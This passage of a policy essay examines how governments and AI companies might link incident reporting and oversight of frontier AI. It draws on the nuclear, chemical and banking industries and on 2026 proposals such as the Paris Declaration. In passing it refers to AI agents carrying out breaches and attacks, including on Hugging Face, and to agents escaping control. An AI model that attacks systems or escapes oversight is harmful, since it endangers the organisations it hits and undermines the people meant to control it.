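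Accepting a report filed with another authority also has a drawback. If every country relied on the American report and the American form left out near misses, no country would hear about them. A common set of questions to which each authority can add its own would be safer.

### When one government blocks another

One arrangement can disable another, as when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI until American tests were complete. Both governments had agreements with both companies, but no rule determined which government would test first. Without a hierarchy, the more powerful government prevails in such conflicts, and in this case that was the companies' home government.

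Cihon and colleagues observe that the United States has led most successful attempts to shift an issue from one forum to another. A similar shift could happen within the country if Congress replaced the state AI laws with a weaker federal one. People abroad would then lose the information that California collects.

Companies also choose which forums to join. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which has no published penalties, but refused to sign the EU's code of practice. xAI accepted only one of the code's three chapters. Both companies were still bound by the AI Act, which limited what they could gain from these choices. Forum shopping does more harm where every option is voluntary, as with the timing of tests or warnings to other countries.

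### Links that do not exist

As of May 2026, the most important gap between the arrangements was the lack of a regular channel for passing the Frontier Model Forum's private warnings to governments. The Forum worries that companies would share less if a warning could trigger legal duties.

A government clearinghouse might address part of this concern. Under Mehta's proposal, company staff, hired testers and independent researchers would report dangers to a coordinator, which would rank the reports by severity and send each to a group of experts specializing in hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or model theft. The groups would be independent of the reporting company and would have plans ready for steps such as cutting off a network or withdrawing access. The reporting form would not require trade secrets.

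Such a clearinghouse would work best if it were separate from the officials who impose fines. American aviation has had this separation since the 1970s. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and cannot punish the pilots, while the Federal Aviation Administration keeps its power to investigate accidents and crimes. An AI clearinghouse could similarly protect companies that report near misses, but not those that conceal serious incidents such as an attack on a hospital.

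California and the EU supervise the same leading developers but have no known agreement to exchange incident reports. Each may therefore have only part of the evidence about a company's failures.

Authorities can avoid blame more easily when the arrangements aren't connected. After the Medicare breach, each authority could reasonably say the incident was outside its remit, which left only OpenAI responsible for warning Australia.

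Duplication has been less of a problem so far. CAISI and UK AISI did different work even in their "joint" tests, and the pilot in which three institutes tested the same model revealed errors that a single institute might have missed. But experts are scarce, and if the planned Standards Authority, the auditors under the White House accord and the evaluators required in Illinois all recruit from the same small group, the public institutes could lose staff they cannot easily replace.

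### The nuclear industry's institute

Other industries show that self-regulation can work alongside public regulation. They also show what happens when self-regulation lacks that support. The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Every company that runs a commercial US power reactor is a member.

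About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies inspects each plant and grades it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but lets the industry's chief executives see how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can also close a plant. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO spent years criticising Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and its two top executives soon left. INPO knew the plant well, but its criticism had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

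INPO's president told a federal commission in 2010 that automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical plant had fallen from about seven a year in the early 1980s to none. The figures can't show how much of this decline came from INPO and how much from the NRC, which tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator had joined INPO, so there was no comparison group. The figures are consistent with Rees's view that INPO and the NRC worked better together.

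### Responsible Care and the problem of free riders

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no comparable support in its early years. The industry's trade association adopted it in 1988, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to follow codes in areas such as pollution and safety, but they reported their own progress, and the association did not expel members for breaking the codes.

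King and Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government pollution data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Members improved more slowly than firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that some firms joined to benefit from the programme's reputation but relied on other members to do the work.

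Such comparisons are difficult because firms that join may differ from those that don't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this with data from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But they also found that membership reduced accidents by about 69% in the same period.

These results may fit together, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and can injure its staff, while ordinary pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies seem to gain more from a shared safety programme when they would suffer much of the harm from a failure themselves. In AI, that would favour cooperation against model theft, which every developer fears, more than cooperation against dangers that fall mainly on outsiders, such as an agent's attack on a foreign government.

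### Colleges of bank supervisors

A supervisory college brings together the authorities that oversee one international bank. The bank's home supervisor usually chairs it, and supervisors from the host countries share information, compare their views of the bank's risks and plan inspections. When the G20 countries met in London in April 2009, 28 colleges existed, and the countries agreed to set up the rest for major cross-border firms by June.

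In the EU's supervisory colleges, home and host supervisors have four months to try to agree on how much capital a banking group needs, and the European Banking Authority can settle a dispute that one of them refers to it. Elsewhere, supervisors use colleges mainly for discussion, and each keeps its own powers.

Cooperation between countries is hardest in a crisis. A supervisory college can give supervisors better information, but it cannot make a government put a foreign country's interests before its own. On 28 September 2008, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put €11.2 billion into Fortis, a bank whose Belgian and Dutch supervisors already worked together. The joint rescue ended five days later, when the Dutch government bought the bank's Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion.

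| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Bank colleges | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the important firms take part | Yes | No | Yes, because supervisors decide | No |
| Outsiders to the firm inspect it | Yes, from INPO and other companies | No general requirement | Yes | Partly, and often by agreement |
| A public authority can act if cooperation fails | Yes | Yes on pollution law, but not on the programme's codes | Yes, each in its own country | In the EU, and to a lesser extent in some US states |
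| Insurers reward good practice | Yes | Not through the programme | Not through the colleges | No general system |
| Firms suffer from one another's accidents | Strongly | To some extent | Strongly | To some extent |

A few companies dominate AI, and an accident at one brings pressure on the rest, a condition that also helped INPO. The Medicare breach was OpenAI's, but Australia's planned duties will cover its competitors too. However, an AI developer that delays a model for safety might lose customers to a rival. Most American electricity companies did not face that risk when they delayed a reactor in 1979, because they had regional monopolies.

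A Frontier Model Forum with compulsory inspections would therefore still need a public authority behind it. A college for each leading developer might be easier to create, since the authorities already exist. For OpenAI, it could include California, the AI Office, CAISI and UK AISI, with Australia joining once it has a regulator. The members could first agree on who calls whom when an agent escapes.

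### The proposals of September 2026

Governments started to discuss such links seriously after the summer's break-ins. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from several regions published a joint statement, reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They called for compulsory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

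The first list of signatories had 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that they included Germany, Kenya, Singapore and Australia, but not the United States or China. The signatories are therefore mostly host countries asking for help with companies that other governments control.

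The statement does not suggest that the proposed institution should inspect or punish companies, so national authorities would still have to act on its findings. The institution would therefore be closer to the Basel Committee than to a global regulator.

Two days after the statement, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for some of the same things. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for telling governments and critical infrastructure operators about new threats. Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with ways for states to assess models.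 Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident.

These appeals deserve some credit, because common standards would also bind the companies calling for them. But even without a treaty, OpenAI and Anthropic could already give every affected government prompt notice of an incident, which OpenAI had failed to do after the Medicare breach. A voluntary promise of such notice, with a deadline and a published list of contacts, would have made the appeals more convincing.

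Stan reported that OpenAI also asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI that improves itself. American leadership may be the most realistic way to get American support, but it would give other countries less say in the standards.

### Washington's refusal

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the objection at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

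Caution about a global body is reasonable because international negotiations can take years, and AI may change several times before they end. According to Cihon and colleagues, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while the trade talks that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. A global body might also give governments that censor AI at home a say over models elsewhere.

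This argument is stronger against one powerful global regulator than against sharing incident reports. The United States already belongs to the nuclear notification convention, which leaves control of American reactors with American authorities. It could accept a similar duty for AI without letting the UN approve its models. China proposed a rival World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, so if the United States stays out of one forum, countries could also turn to another where it has less influence.

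### The Paris Declaration and the Manchester Compact

Nine governments and nine companies signed a more practical document in Paris on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) names the Seoul commitments and the September statement as foundations. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Google, Meta, xAI and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

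The signatories agreed to develop a common way to evaluate models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public collection of testing tools. Developers also committed to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, a stage that many earlier arrangements neglected. Governments committed to secure channels for whistleblowers, which could help employees in California whom S.B. 53 does not protect when they report abroad.

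The declaration is weaker on warnings. It supports companies and governments sharing information with each other about serious incidents, but leaves open "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". It contains no deadline, list of contacts or penalty. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could argue that it need not change much.

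The arrangement's mixed membership is still an advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it themselves, so they could give a host government information without waiting for Washington to make an agreement. The White House might object, as the September dispute suggests, but asking the companies to hide an attack from its victim would be much harder to defend than asking to test a model first.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered to use Britain's G20 presidency to arrange a wider AI agreement, now called the Manchester Compact, and presents Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He said on 30 November that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

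The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the Compact could reach the two governments missing from the September and Paris texts. But the G20 works by consensus, which puts each government in a strong position to weaken the wording. Cihon and colleagues describe this as a choice between breadth and depth. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept most of its duties voluntary so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

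The search for a global arrangement could also delay Britain's own AI law by more than a year. Britain has put the global arrangement first, despite pressure from Parliament reported by Business Quarter. The G20 leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

Australia signed the September statement and is also preparing its own law. That approach seems better, because a national regulator could start work before any global agreement and would have something to contribute to one. While Britain negotiates, it could likewise give UK AISI a legal right to test models on the British market. The countries that signed in Paris could also agree now on a common incident form and a 24-hour contact point, and invite the G20 to adopt both in Manchester.
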